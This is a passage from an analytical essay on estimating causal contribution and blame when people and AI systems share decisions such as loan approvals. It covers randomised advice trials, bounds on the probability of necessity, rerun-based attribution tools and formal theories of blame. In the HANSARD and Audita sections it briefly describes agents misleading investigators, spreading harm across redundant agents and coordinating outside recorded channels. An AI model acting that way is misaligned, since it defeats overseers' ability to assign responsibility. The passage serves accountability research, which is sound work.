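The reasonableness score also has a weakness, because it depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs by 10 doesn't change which action is best, but it raises the score for refusing from almost 0 to 0.20. Douer and Meyer observe that most scores are near 0 or 1 and attribute this to the exponential function. The size of the payoffs matters too, so a score between 0 and 1 means little unless someone can justify the scale. The score is also closer to a judgement of blame than to a measure of causal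 contribution.

### Tired officers

The original formula assumes a stable system, but the system can change within a day. Suppose A follows M on 70 percent of files in the morning and on 99 percent in the afternoon, when she is tired. If M recommends refusal half the time, her share falls from 0.88 to 0.08. A bank that pooled equal numbers of morning and afternoon files would calculate a share of 0.62, which is too low for the morning and too high for the afternoon.

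*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models situations that change in this way, using the strength of causation to estimate how far automation sways a person. In the test case, automation had to be highly sensitive to have much influence, but even highly sensitive automation was unlikely to sway a person who was also good at the task. The results depended so much on the person's ability, which fatigue can reduce, that Saad and Meyer speak of a "Responsibility Cliff".

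The timing of advice may also matter. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of linked decisions with a support system. Most made up their minds at the first stage, and they relied on the system's perceived accuracy, which did not always match its actual accuracy. If loan officers behave similarly, a recommendation at the start of a file could influence them more than the same recommendation at the end.

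### Requiring a person to approve

Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is much more capable than the person using it, the person's causal share will almost inevitably be small, even if she formally makes the decision. In their calculations for a weapon system that classifies targets, an operator's share fell below 20 percent once the system's sensitivity was more than double hers, and was close to zero when it was three times hers. They call simple demands to keep a human in the loop misleading and possibly futile. In their clearest case, an operator in a closed room authorises every shot but makes no causal contribution, because she presses the button whenever a light goes on.

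The same argument applies to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions in the EU. Institutions can comply by adding a person, but she will base her decisions largely on the system's output. If she also carries the liability, she becomes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.

This is a strong argument against treating a signature as proof of human influence, but a weaker one against having the person there. Suppose M is wrong on one file in a hundred, and A catches every one of those errors and follows M on the rest. Her share is only 0.08, but she has removed all of M's mistakes. Her average share is low because M is rarely wrong, and the bank can't use it to judge how much her few departures from M were worth.

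"Inevitably" is also too strong. The claim holds for an ideal user who wants what the system's designers want, and the weak students kept a large share because they weren't ideal users. People can also keep a share for better reasons, such as weighing mistakes differently from the system. In the weapon calculations, an operator whose system was three times as sensitive as she was had a share below 10 percent when the system was set to weigh mistakes as she did. When their thresholds differed more than tenfold, her share rose to between 40 and 50 percent. A bank's officers and M's developers may disagree about how many defaults are worth risking to avoid one wrongful refusal, and M's better predictions of defaults don't show that its developers are right about that.

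The form of the requirement also matters. The ResQu model gives the same share whether a person must approve each action or can only stop it, if we ignore the time she has. But people seem to treat the two roles differently. In an experiment with 400 participants, Saad and Meyer (2025, *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*) found that people who supervised an automated decision-maker tended to contribute less than people whom the system only advised. A bank that wants its officers' judgement therefore has some reason to present M's output as advice rather than as a decision awaiting approval.

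A better reason for A to depart from M's recommendation is that she has information that M lacks. Douer and Meyer advise designers that people have a substantial share only when they add something to what the system can do, such as an independent source of information. Requiring officers to speak to applicants before refusing them would increase the officers' share more than requiring a second signature on M's recommendation.

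Requiring a minimum human share would not ensure that officers examine each case. If a regulator set the minimum at 0.4, an officer could meet it by reversing one in ten of M's recommendations at random, without opening any files.

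## How can the contribution be estimated when the alternative never happened?

If officer A usually agrees with M, she may be following its recommendations or noticing the same bad debts herself. To find out which, the bank would have to compare her decision on a file after seeing M's recommendation with her decision on the same file without it. But the bank can observe only one of these decisions, because she can't forget a recommendation she has read, and if she decides without one, nobody learns what she would have decided after seeing it.

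The AI system's contribution is hardest to estimate when the human agrees with it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* makes this point about judges who see a risk score. When a judge's decision matches the score's recommendation, the record doesn't show what the judge would have decided alone.

### Showing the advice on half of the files

The bank can make the comparison for a large group of files, though not for a single one. It computes M's recommendation for every application, shows it to the officers on a random half of the files, and withholds it on the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves should contain similar applicants. If the refusal rates differ by more than chance would produce, the bank can attribute the difference to showing the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does AI help humans make better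 decisions?* that this design works even where the law requires a human to decide, because a human decides every case in both halves.

Researchers ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

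Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. Judging by those totals, the PSA had almost no effect on decisions. But Ben-Michael and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the PSA recommended, whether or not the judge saw it:

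| PSA's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The PSA shifted the judge's decisions in both directions, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Overall, the judge's agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, with a standard error of 2 points. This suggests that the PSA changed at least one decision in eighteen. The true share could be higher, because any case in which the PSA moved the judge away from its recommendation would offset one in which it moved the judge towards it.

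*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which found modest shifts of the same kind. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45 percent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it wasn't. But the share of people who committed a new crime did not differ significantly between cases with the PSA (28 percent) and cases without it (27 percent), and neither did missed court dates or days in jail.

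So the PSA affected decisions but had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. Griffin and colleagues tentatively explain this by suggesting that the scores did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones, and that bail itself seemed to alter the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even an excellent risk score could not have prevented much crime by changing bail decisions.

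### Counting mistakes that nobody sees

A bank also has trouble measuring whether M's advice improves decisions, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial partly solves this problem.

Suppose that, out of every 1,000 applicants, 600 borrow and repay when officers decide without M's advice, and 620 do so when officers have it. Because the files were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would repay if they got a loan. The advice must therefore have prevented about 20 mistaken refusals. If defaults also fall from 60 to 50, the officers make 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 files. The bank can work this out even if it doesn't know how many good applicants it still refuses.

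The method assumes that M's advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision. It would fail if officers told borrowers about M's prediction and this changed how the borrowers behaved. In Dane County, the judge's overall rate of mistakes was the same with and without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, at least for missed court dates and new violent crime.

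### What a trial compares

This kind of trial compares showing advice with withholding it, which is only one possible baseline. If M both advises the panel and votes on it, M's vote is counted in both halves of the trial, so the trial measures M's effect through the officers but leaves out the direct effect of its vote.

Other people may also react to the advice. In Dane County, the prosecuting and defence lawyers could see the PSA whenever the judge could. The measured effect therefore includes any change in the lawyers' arguments, and a court that showed the score only to the judge might get a different result.

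An officer who sees M's recommendations on half of her files may learn from them and judge the other half differently. The two halves would then look more alike, and the bank would underestimate M's effect. Assigning each officer to work either always or never with M avoids this, but the bank then needs enough officers for their personal differences to average out. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design changes the effect it measures.

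### From the average to one refusal

Suppose the bank runs the trial, and officers refuse 40 percent of applicants when they see M's advice and 30 percent when they don't. An applicant refused by an officer who saw the advice wants to know how likely it is that she would have got her loan without it. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur.

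The trial doesn't determine PN, but it does limit it. Let p₁ be the refusal rate with advice and p₀ the rate without. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that in a randomised trial

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₀ = 0.3, the lower bound is 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent, and the upper bound is 0.4/0.4, or 100 percent. The reason for such a wide range is that very different groups of 100 applicants would produce the same two refusal rates:

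| Applicants | Advice never prevents a refusal | Advice prevents 10 refusals | Advice prevents 30 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with or without advice | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Refused only with advice | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Refused only without advice | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Granted a loan with or without advice | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of refusals with advice that depended on it | 25% | 50% | 100% |

In each column, 40 applicants are refused with advice and 30 without. A bigger trial would measure those rates more precisely, but it couldn't distinguish the columns, because nobody is in both halves of the trial. Tian and Pearl prove that their bounds can't be narrowed without more information or stronger assumptions.

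The upper bound falls below 100 percent when refusals are common enough. If officers refuse 80 percent of applicants with the advice and 60 percent without it, the lower bound is still 25 percent, but the upper bound is 50 percent. Only 40 applicants in 100 would have got a loan without it, so at most 40 of the 80 refusals can have depended on the advice.

Assuming that M's advice never prevents a refusal also narrows the range to a single number, because PN then equals its lower bound, here 25 percent. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is much less reasonable for M, which recommends approval on some files and may lead an officer to approve a file they would otherwise have refused.

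Courts have faced the same difficulty with drugs and toxins, and have often used a relative risk above 2 as the criterion for legal responsibility. In the loan example, the refusal rate would have to be more than twice as high with advice as without. If the comparison is free of confounding, a relative risk above 2 means that PN must exceed 50 percent, which is enough to establish that a cause was "more probable than not". But a relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out a PN above 50 percent. In the loan example the relative risk is 1.33, yet PN could be as high as 100 percent.

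### Using what the bank knows about the applicant

The bank knows more about the applicant than which half of the trial she was in. In particular, it knows what M recommended. Suppose M recommends refusal on half of the files, and the refusal rates are as follows:

| M's recommendation | Refused with advice | Refused without advice | Bounds on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 70% | 40% | 43%–86% |
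| Approve | 10% | 20% | 0%–100% |

The overall rates are still 40 and 30 percent. But if M recommended refusing the applicant, the probability that her refusal depended on the advice is now between 43 and 86 percent. For all refusals made with advice, the range narrows from 25–100 percent to 37.5–87.5 percent. The table also rules out the earlier assumption that advice never prevents a refusal, because refusals fell when M recommended approval. The weaker assumption that a recommendation to refuse never makes an officer approve is more plausible. If it is true, PN for this applicant is exactly 43 percent.

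The Dane County figures show how little a real trial may reveal about one person. If the judge imposed cash bail after seeing a recommendation for it, the same formula gives a probability between 16 and 100 percent that the person would have got a signature bond without the recommendation. The lower bound is itself uncertain because it comes from two groups of about 340 cases each.

Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, prove that bounds of this kind are the best possible given the extra information. They also give an example in which the average is misleading. In terms of the loan example, suppose half of the applicants are self-employed and half have salaries. M's advice raises the refusal rate among the self-employed from 10 to 40 percent and cuts it among the salaried from 80 to 10 percent. Out of every 100 applicants,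 officers then refuse 25 instead of 45. Of those 25, 20 are self-employed, and officers would have refused at most 5 of these 20 without the advice. At least 15 of the 25 refusals, or 60 percent, therefore depended on the advice, even though it reduced refusals overall.

A bank shouldn't split its applicants into hundreds of small groups, because the lower bound can then rise well above zero even if the advice does nothing. In a small group, the refusal rate with advice will sometimes exceed the rate without it by luck, and the lower bound includes every such excess but none of the shortfalls. Zhang and colleagues give a method for calculating confidence intervals, but it requires that few applicants belong to groups in which the advice has almost no effect. They suggest using broader groups if that condition looks doubtful, though this widens the bounds.

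An analyst who knows only part of the procedure's causal structure can also use it to tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this by ruling out combinations of counterfactual outcomes that the known part doesn't allow.

### When officers choose whether to look

Outside a trial, officers may consult M only when they want to, which can make the bank's ordinary records misleading. Suppose they consult M on 50 of 100 files, and most of those 50 are doubtful. They refuse 30 of those 50, but only 5 of the other 50. If the bank treated these records as a randomised trial, it would calculate a lower bound of 83 percent.

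A trial can correct this. Suppose it shows that without M the officers would refuse 30 of the 100 applicants. They refused five of those without consulting M, so the other 25 must be among the 50 files on which they did consult it. They actually refused 30 of those 50, so at least 5 of the 30 refusals, or 17 percent, depended on the consultation. At most 25 of them did, because only 25 of the 50 applicants would have got a loan without M, so the 83 percent that looked like a minimum is actually the maximum. Tian and Pearl's general formula combines trial and observational data in this way, and it can produce limits that neither could provide alone.

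### Rerunning the machines

Because M is a computer program, the bank can restore the same version, give it the same file with one figure changed, and see what it recommends. None of the methods above makes use of this. If AI systems carried out every step of a decision, the bank could change one step and rerun everything after it. Rerunning brings the analyst much closer to what would have happened otherwise than an average can.

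Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, use reruns to rank the agents in workflows where several language models pass work to one another. For a set of typical requests, they record what each agent produced. They then have a language model write a replacement for one agent's output that is as different as possible but still a valid response, and let the workflow continue from there. The agent's score depends on two things:

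- how much the meaning of the final output changed, adjusted for how drastic the replacement was and how many agents were still to act;
- how much the sequence of agents changed.

Reruns take time, so CAIR does them in advance on typical requests. When a new request arrives, CAIR finds the most similar typical request and uses the ranking already computed for it.

CAIR was tested on 30 workflows that covered 230 functions and included no people. It agreed with a reference method about the most influential agent 76 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the best method that looked only at how the agents were connected. In simple chains, CAIR agreed only 35 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the connection-based method. The reference method was itself an estimate, based on Shapley values from a separate statistical model, so these figures measure agreement between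 methods rather than accuracy.

CAIR's measure of change would be a poor choice for loan decisions. By that measure, two letters that differ only in the word "not" may be closer in meaning than two refusals that are worded differently, so a bank should compare the decisions themselves. CAIR also changes one agent at a time, which makes it unreliable when agents are redundant.

### Two proposals for redundant agents

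Two papers from August 2026 try to handle redundancy. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for finding which AI agents or robots caused an accident or a faulty result. Each agent signs its messages and states which earlier messages it acted on. After a harmful outcome, the system discards commands whose effects never reached that outcome. It then looks for causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, computes a degree of responsibility, and reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the risk of harm falls.

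In one test case, two agents each issue a command that is enough on its own to cause an accident. Removing either command alone changes nothing, so a method that tests one command at a time gives both agents zero. Audita finds that removing both would have prevented the accident and gives each agent 1/2, as in a 3–0 refusal by the loan panel.

Du and Chen tested Audita on real language models and in simulated accidents. In the first test, teams of models tried to solve school mathematics problems and sometimes failed. The error in Audita's scores was about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the Shapley value and 0.59 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The correct scores also took into account whether an agent had violated a duty, so these errors do not measure only how well each method estimates causal contribution. When Du and Chen removed the duty checks, Audita's error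 rose to 0.41, the same as for changing one step at a time, which means that most of its advantage in this test came from judging fault.

Du and Chen based the simulated accidents on 42 public records of accidents with robots, and Audita recovered every planted answer exactly. But the planted answers followed the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the test shows only that the program computes this definition correctly. It doesn't show that the definition is right. Du and Chen acknowledge that they have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

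Exact replay requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and a server that handles one rerun at a time, because processing several requests together can alter the rounding. For models that run on another company's servers, Audita can only repeat the rerun many times and report a statistical result. On a benchmark of 184 old logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita did no better at naming the responsible agent than language models that only read the logs. When the experimenters moved 31 percent of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, about 0.16 of the responsibility became invisible. An unrecorded conversation between two loan officers about M's recommendation would create the same kind of gap.

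Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a design for investigating harm when the agents themselves may try to mislead the investigator. They worry that someone could spread a harmful act over so many interchangeable agents that no single one made a difference. In their replay, the investigator silences an agent and lets all the others react. Its effect, v, is how much this lowers the probability of the harm. They then compare the effect of silencing everyone with the sum of the separate effects:

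ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent) / v(all agents).

They call ρ, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, the synergy residual. Suppose AI systems hold all three seats on the loan panel, and a refusal still takes two rejections when one system is silenced. In a 3–0 refusal, silencing any one system changes nothing, but silencing all three produces a loan, so ρ = 1. Only silencing agents jointly would have removed the harm. In a 2–1 refusal, silencing either of the two systems that rejected the application produces a loan, so the separate effects add up to 2 and ρ = −1.

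The residual can miss redundancy if another agent was indispensable. Suppose a refusal requires M's recommendation and confirmation from at least one of two checking systems, and both confirm it. M's effect is 1 and each checker's is 0, so ρ = 0, the same as if M had decided alone. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases. They also warn that engineers often add spare agents for reliability, which looks the same as an attempt to hide responsibility.

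Sardianos and colleagues also use Halpern's 2015 definition, but they reject the degree of responsibility because its original formula, 1/(1 + k), doesn't fit that definition. Instead, they report the number of agents whose inaction the investigator had to hold fixed before the cause made a difference. Audita avoids this problem by using the formula adapted to the 2015 definition. For the same 3–0 refusal, Audita would report 1/2 for each system, while HANSARD would report a residual of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3 each.

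HANSARD exists only as a design and reports no experiments. It identifies the validity of replay as the largest open problem, particularly when a supplier changes its model without telling anyone. In that case, it recommends that the investigator make no causal claim.

### The officer cannot be rerun

Audita's records can include human supervisors, but its exact replays cannot include them, because Officer A cannot return to the morning of the decision with no memory of the file.

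Suppose the applicant discovers that M misread her income. The bank can rerun M with the right figure and learn that M would have recommended approval. To find out whether she would have got the loan, the bank must also use evidence from other files to estimate how A would have responded.

A trial that shows or withholds M's advice doesn't quite supply this evidence, because it doesn't compare a recommendation to refuse with a recommendation to approve on similar files. The bank would have to randomise the recommendation itself, which means giving officers advice that M didn't produce. Doing this with live applications would put applicants' loans at risk. The bank could use closed files, but officers may decide differently when they know nobody's loan depends on it. In either case, the result for this applicant would be a probability, or a range of probabilities, combined with an exact rerun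 of M.

### Share of the work and difference made

Companies often report how much of the work an AI system did, which is far easier to measure than what would have happened without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that as of May, its AI model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

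In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, and wrote that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

These statements are compatible because the 80 percent describes who wrote the code, while acceleration depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Engineers would then have written some of that code themselves, and nobody would have written the rest. Progress also depends on work other than coding. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time in a research project, and an AI system makes it eight times faster. Coding then takes 5 percent of the original time and everything else still takes 60 percent, so the whole project goes only about one and a half times as fast.

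The gap between how much M writes and how much it affects decisions can be even wider in the loan example. If M drafts every refusal letter after the officers have voted, it writes all the text without changing any decision. It could also determine every decision with a one-word recommendation, if the officers always follow it.

Anthropic could run a trial that allows Claude on a random half of its programming tasks. This would estimate how much time Claude saves on a task, but not how far the company would have got without Claude, because its engineers would still choose projects and make plans expecting to have Claude for half of their tasks.

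## When does causal contribution amount to blame?

Even with a perfect estimate of what M and the officers changed, the bank would not know whom to blame for a mistaken refusal. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on joint work by people and AI systems, argues that a record of AI influence can show where a system shaped a judgement, but not who is responsible when the judgement causes harm. Blame also depends on what each agent knew or should have known, and on what each would have had to give up to act differently.

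### Blame as expected responsibility

Suppose officer A votes to reject an application without knowing how M and B are voting. She thinks it equally likely that they are split or that both reject. If they are split, her vote is pivotal and her degree of responsibility is 1. If both reject, it is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern define her degree of blame as the average of these values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

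½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

The voter's blame is 0.75 however the others actually vote, because it depends on what she believed when she voted. She thought there was an even chance that her vote would decide the outcome. If the result is a 3–0 refusal, her degree of responsibility is only 1/2, but her blame is still 0.75.

She might also have thought that M and B could both approve. The bank would then have made the loan, and her responsibility for a refusal would have been 0. If all three possibilities seem equally likely to her, her blame is (1 + ½ + 0)/3, or 0.5. Once she hears that the bank refused the loan, she can rule out the third possibility, and her blame under her new beliefs is 0.75.

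A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds blanks can have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. If only actual beliefs counted, carelessness would be an excuse, so Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use the beliefs the agent should have had. They note that different legal theories have relied on the agent's beliefs before the act, the beliefs the agent should have had, and the agent's beliefs afterwards.

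So far, A's blame has not depended on whether the refusal was a mistake. To restrict blame to mistakes, we can define the outcome as the refusal of a creditworthy applicant. Suppose A glances at the file and estimates a 10 percent chance that the applicant is creditworthy, when a proper reading would have led her to estimate 90 percent. If her expectations about the other votes stay the same, her blame is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 by her actual beliefs and 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by the beliefs she should have had, so the standard of care affects her blame much more here than the vote count does.

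### The cost of doing otherwise

This measure doesn't account for what A would have lost by voting differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on whether Bob acted, but few people would blame Bob for not acting.

Their degree of blameworthiness starts with how much the agent's action a raised the probability of the outcome, compared with an alternative a′:

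δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)).

They then multiply δ by

(N − extra cost of a′) / N,

where the extra cost is 0 if a′ was no more costly than a. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

If A again thinks the others are equally likely to split or both reject, approving would have cut the chance of a refusal from 1 to 0.5, so δ is 0.5. This is lower than Chockler and Halpern's 0.75 because A now gets no blame for the case in which her vote would have been redundant.

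Suppose an approval requires a long written justification, which takes A 20 units of effort. She could also have asked for a second look at the file, which would have taken 5 units and reduced the chance of a refusal by 0.3.

| Alternative to rejecting | δ | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 100 | Blameworthiness if N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, with a written justification | 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
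| Ask for a second look | 0.3 | 5 | 0.285 | 0.24 |

With N = 100, A's blameworthiness is 0.40, for failing to approve. With N = 25, it is 0.24, for failing to ask for a second look. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. A bank that used the formula would therefore have to defend its choice of N as a policy, because no evidence about the case could determine the right value.

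An agent can be blamed for an outcome only if a better option would have made that particular outcome less likely. In one of their examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of death to 0.2. Leaving costs aside, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the other five.

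### When everyone expects the others to do it

If A and B are each certain that the other two members of the panel will reject, δ is 0 for both of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognised this problem using an example of fishermen who together exhaust a lake. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen and a stock of fish that will die out if 10 or more of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, and overfishes too. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

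Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blameworthiness of the group. They compare the probability of the outcome with what it would have been had the group coordinated, and discount the difference by the cost of coordinating. The fishermen have little blameworthiness as a group if they had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a system of fines. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

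In a 3–0 refusal, any two members of the panel could have approved the loan by voting together. If coordinating would have cost nothing, the group's blameworthiness is 1 and each member gets 1/3. If instead the officers, A and B, could have conferred with each other but had no way to change M's vote, only groups that include both officers could have prevented the refusal, so A and B get 1/2 each and M gets 0. If conferring would have cost them 20 and N is 100, their shares fall to 0.4 each, and nobody gets the remaining 0.2.

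Treating M's vote as fixed puts all the blame on the officers. That is reasonable when asking what they could have done that morning, but less so when the inquiry includes the developer, who could have changed M's vote months earlier.

In Friedenberg and Halpern's longer example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. All seven think passing the bill would be better, but five vote against it for reasons such as pressure from constituents. One of the five believes each colleague has a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believes each member who joins a lobbying effort would raise everyone's chance by 5 points, at a cost of 100, and that switching her own vote would cost her 2,000. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. If switching cost her only 500, hers would be 0.120. If she thought each lobbyist would add only 3 points, the group's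 blameworthiness would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote would matter more.

If she had held the original beliefs and voted for the bill, she would still have a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have lobbied the others. The same reasoning applies to an officer who votes against a refusal but never tells her colleagues what she noticed in the file, if the bank lets them confer.

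Some dispute that the members' shares must add up to the group's total. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility can't always be divided. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the ingredients in combination rather than in fixed amounts from each.

### A framework for people and AI systems

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin adapt these ideas to an arrangement in which an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest, meaning it passes them to a person. If a bank adopted this arrangement, M would grant or refuse clear applications and flag doubtful ones for A.

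Let a be the decision to use the combined process and a′ the decision to let people handle every case. The blameworthiness of a for errors is then

γ × max(0, P(error with a) − P(error with a′)),

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on how much each process costs to run. If officers alone would wrongly refuse 5 percent of good applicants and the combined process wrongly refuses 8 percent, the blameworthiness is 0.03 before the discount. The formula evaluates the bank's choice of process and not anything that M did with a particular file.

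Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't specify how to calculate γ, and it is harder to justify than the discount for Bob. Bob would have died rescuing Tom. The bank keeps the money it saves by using M, while the extra errors harm rejected applicants, so it is not obvious why the saving should reduce the bank's blame.

The framework classifies a single error as inevitable if the human-only process would also have made it, and as avoidable if not.

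| Type of error | AI system flagged the case | AI system did not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | The human who decided | The AI system and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| Avoidable | No separate rule | The AI system and the designer of the flagging mechanism |

The framework has no separate rule for avoidable errors in flagged cases, on the assumption that flagging prevents them. But in its diagram, the person reviewing a flagged case also sees the AI system's output. If M flags a file with a tentative "refuse", A may refuse an applicant she would have accepted without M's output. The general rule for avoidable errors holds an AI system responsible when it made the decision, but here A made it. An AI system can easily cause such errors, so a bank using the framework would need to add a rule for them.

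### The two case studies

In the first case study, GPT-4 replaced one of the two human graders of essays by American eighth-grade students. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin compared the new totals with the dataset's grades, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement was 0.478, and they reported a blameworthiness of 0.522 (1 − 0.478).

This doesn't follow their own definition, which compares the error probabilities of two processes. The agreement score isn't a probability, and they report no score for two human graders. A comparison with two human graders would also have favoured the humans, because the dataset's grades are mostly sums of two human graders' scores. The 0.522 therefore shows how far the mixed pair departed from human grading, not how often it graded badly.

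The second is the simulation of pneumonia diagnosis described earlier, in which a stronger neural network stood in for the doctor. The weaker network flagged 2 of the 85 inevitable errors and left 83 unflagged. The AI system and the designer of the flagging mechanism are therefore responsible for those 83 errors and the 73 avoidable ones, or 156 of 158, and the "doctor" is responsible for 2. The "doctor" would have made more than half of those 156 errors anyway.

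The weaker network was a basic design, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figures are no guide to how current systems perform.

### Does the Shapley value blame whoever contributes most?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin argue that the Shapley value assigns more blame to agents who contribute more to a task, which is partly why they developed their framework. They cite a paper on using the Shapley value for a different purpose, to measure how important each input is to a model's predictions.

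The objection fails if "contribute" means doing more of the work. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' version, the Shapley value divides the loss that better decisions would have avoided. Suppose M decides 90 files as well as anyone could, while A decides 10 separate files and makes two avoidable mistakes. A gets all the blame, although M did nine times as much work. Friedenberg and Halpern's version also depends on what agents could have done to prevent the outcome.

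If "contribute" means contributing to the loss, the claim is true but isn't an objection, because those agents should get more blame. The Shapley value's real defect, noted earlier, is that an agent's blame can rise when it switches to a better policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues found this in a simulation with two agents. One steered across a grid, and the other, the overseer, could take a penalty to override its moves, based on a model of the first agent's behavior. The overseer performed best when its model was accurate, but the Shapley value assigned it less blame with some inaccurate models.

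Replacing the Shapley value wouldn't necessarily help. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can simultaneously divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to agents who never contribute to the loss, and never increase an agent's blame for an improvement. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin avoid this conflict only because they assign responsibility by category instead of dividing a total.

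### An error that flagging would not have prevented

Suppose M refuses a creditworthy applicant without flagging her file, and A would have refused her too. Flagging would have changed nothing, but M and the designer of its flagging mechanism are still responsible under the framework. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, but they argue that a responsible AI system should always consider whether asking a human might reduce the chance of an error.

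Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula offers some support for the claim. Suppose officers catch one in four of M's mistaken refusals. Leaving such a refusal unflagged raises the chance that it will stand from 0.75 to 1, so δ is 0.25 before any discount for cost. It was a matter of luck that A would have missed this particular mistake. M is like the marksmen with blanks, who bore some blame for a death they did not cause. The claim is therefore defensible if "responsible" refers to blame, judged by what it was reasonable to expect beforehand, but false if it refers to causal contribution to the refusal.

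A stricter theory of blame would reject even the defensible version. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) holds that an agent is blamable for an outcome only if it occurred and the agent knew how to prevent it. Flagging would not have prevented this refusal, so nobody could have known that it would. But the test can also be harsh. When A passes a bad loan in the chain, she always knew she could prevent it by rejecting it. Taken literally, the test makes her blamable however carefully she read the file.

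The argument from expectations also doesn't fully support the framework. Suppose M leaves a file unflagged only when its chance of error is 2 percent, and A would catch half of those errors on review. M will make about 20 errors in 1,000 unflagged files, and A would have to review all 1,000 to prevent about 10 of them. If the bank reasonably decides that this isn't worth the cost, the errors aren't evidence that anything was wrong with M or its flagging. Under the framework, both M and the designer would still be responsible for all 20.

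A better test would be whether the system's confidence was justified when it made the decision. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin suggest that the 83 unflagged errors in the X-ray study reflect overconfidence. They may be right, but to check this we would need to know how many images the weaker network decided alone and how confident it was about each.

### Who bears the AI system's share?

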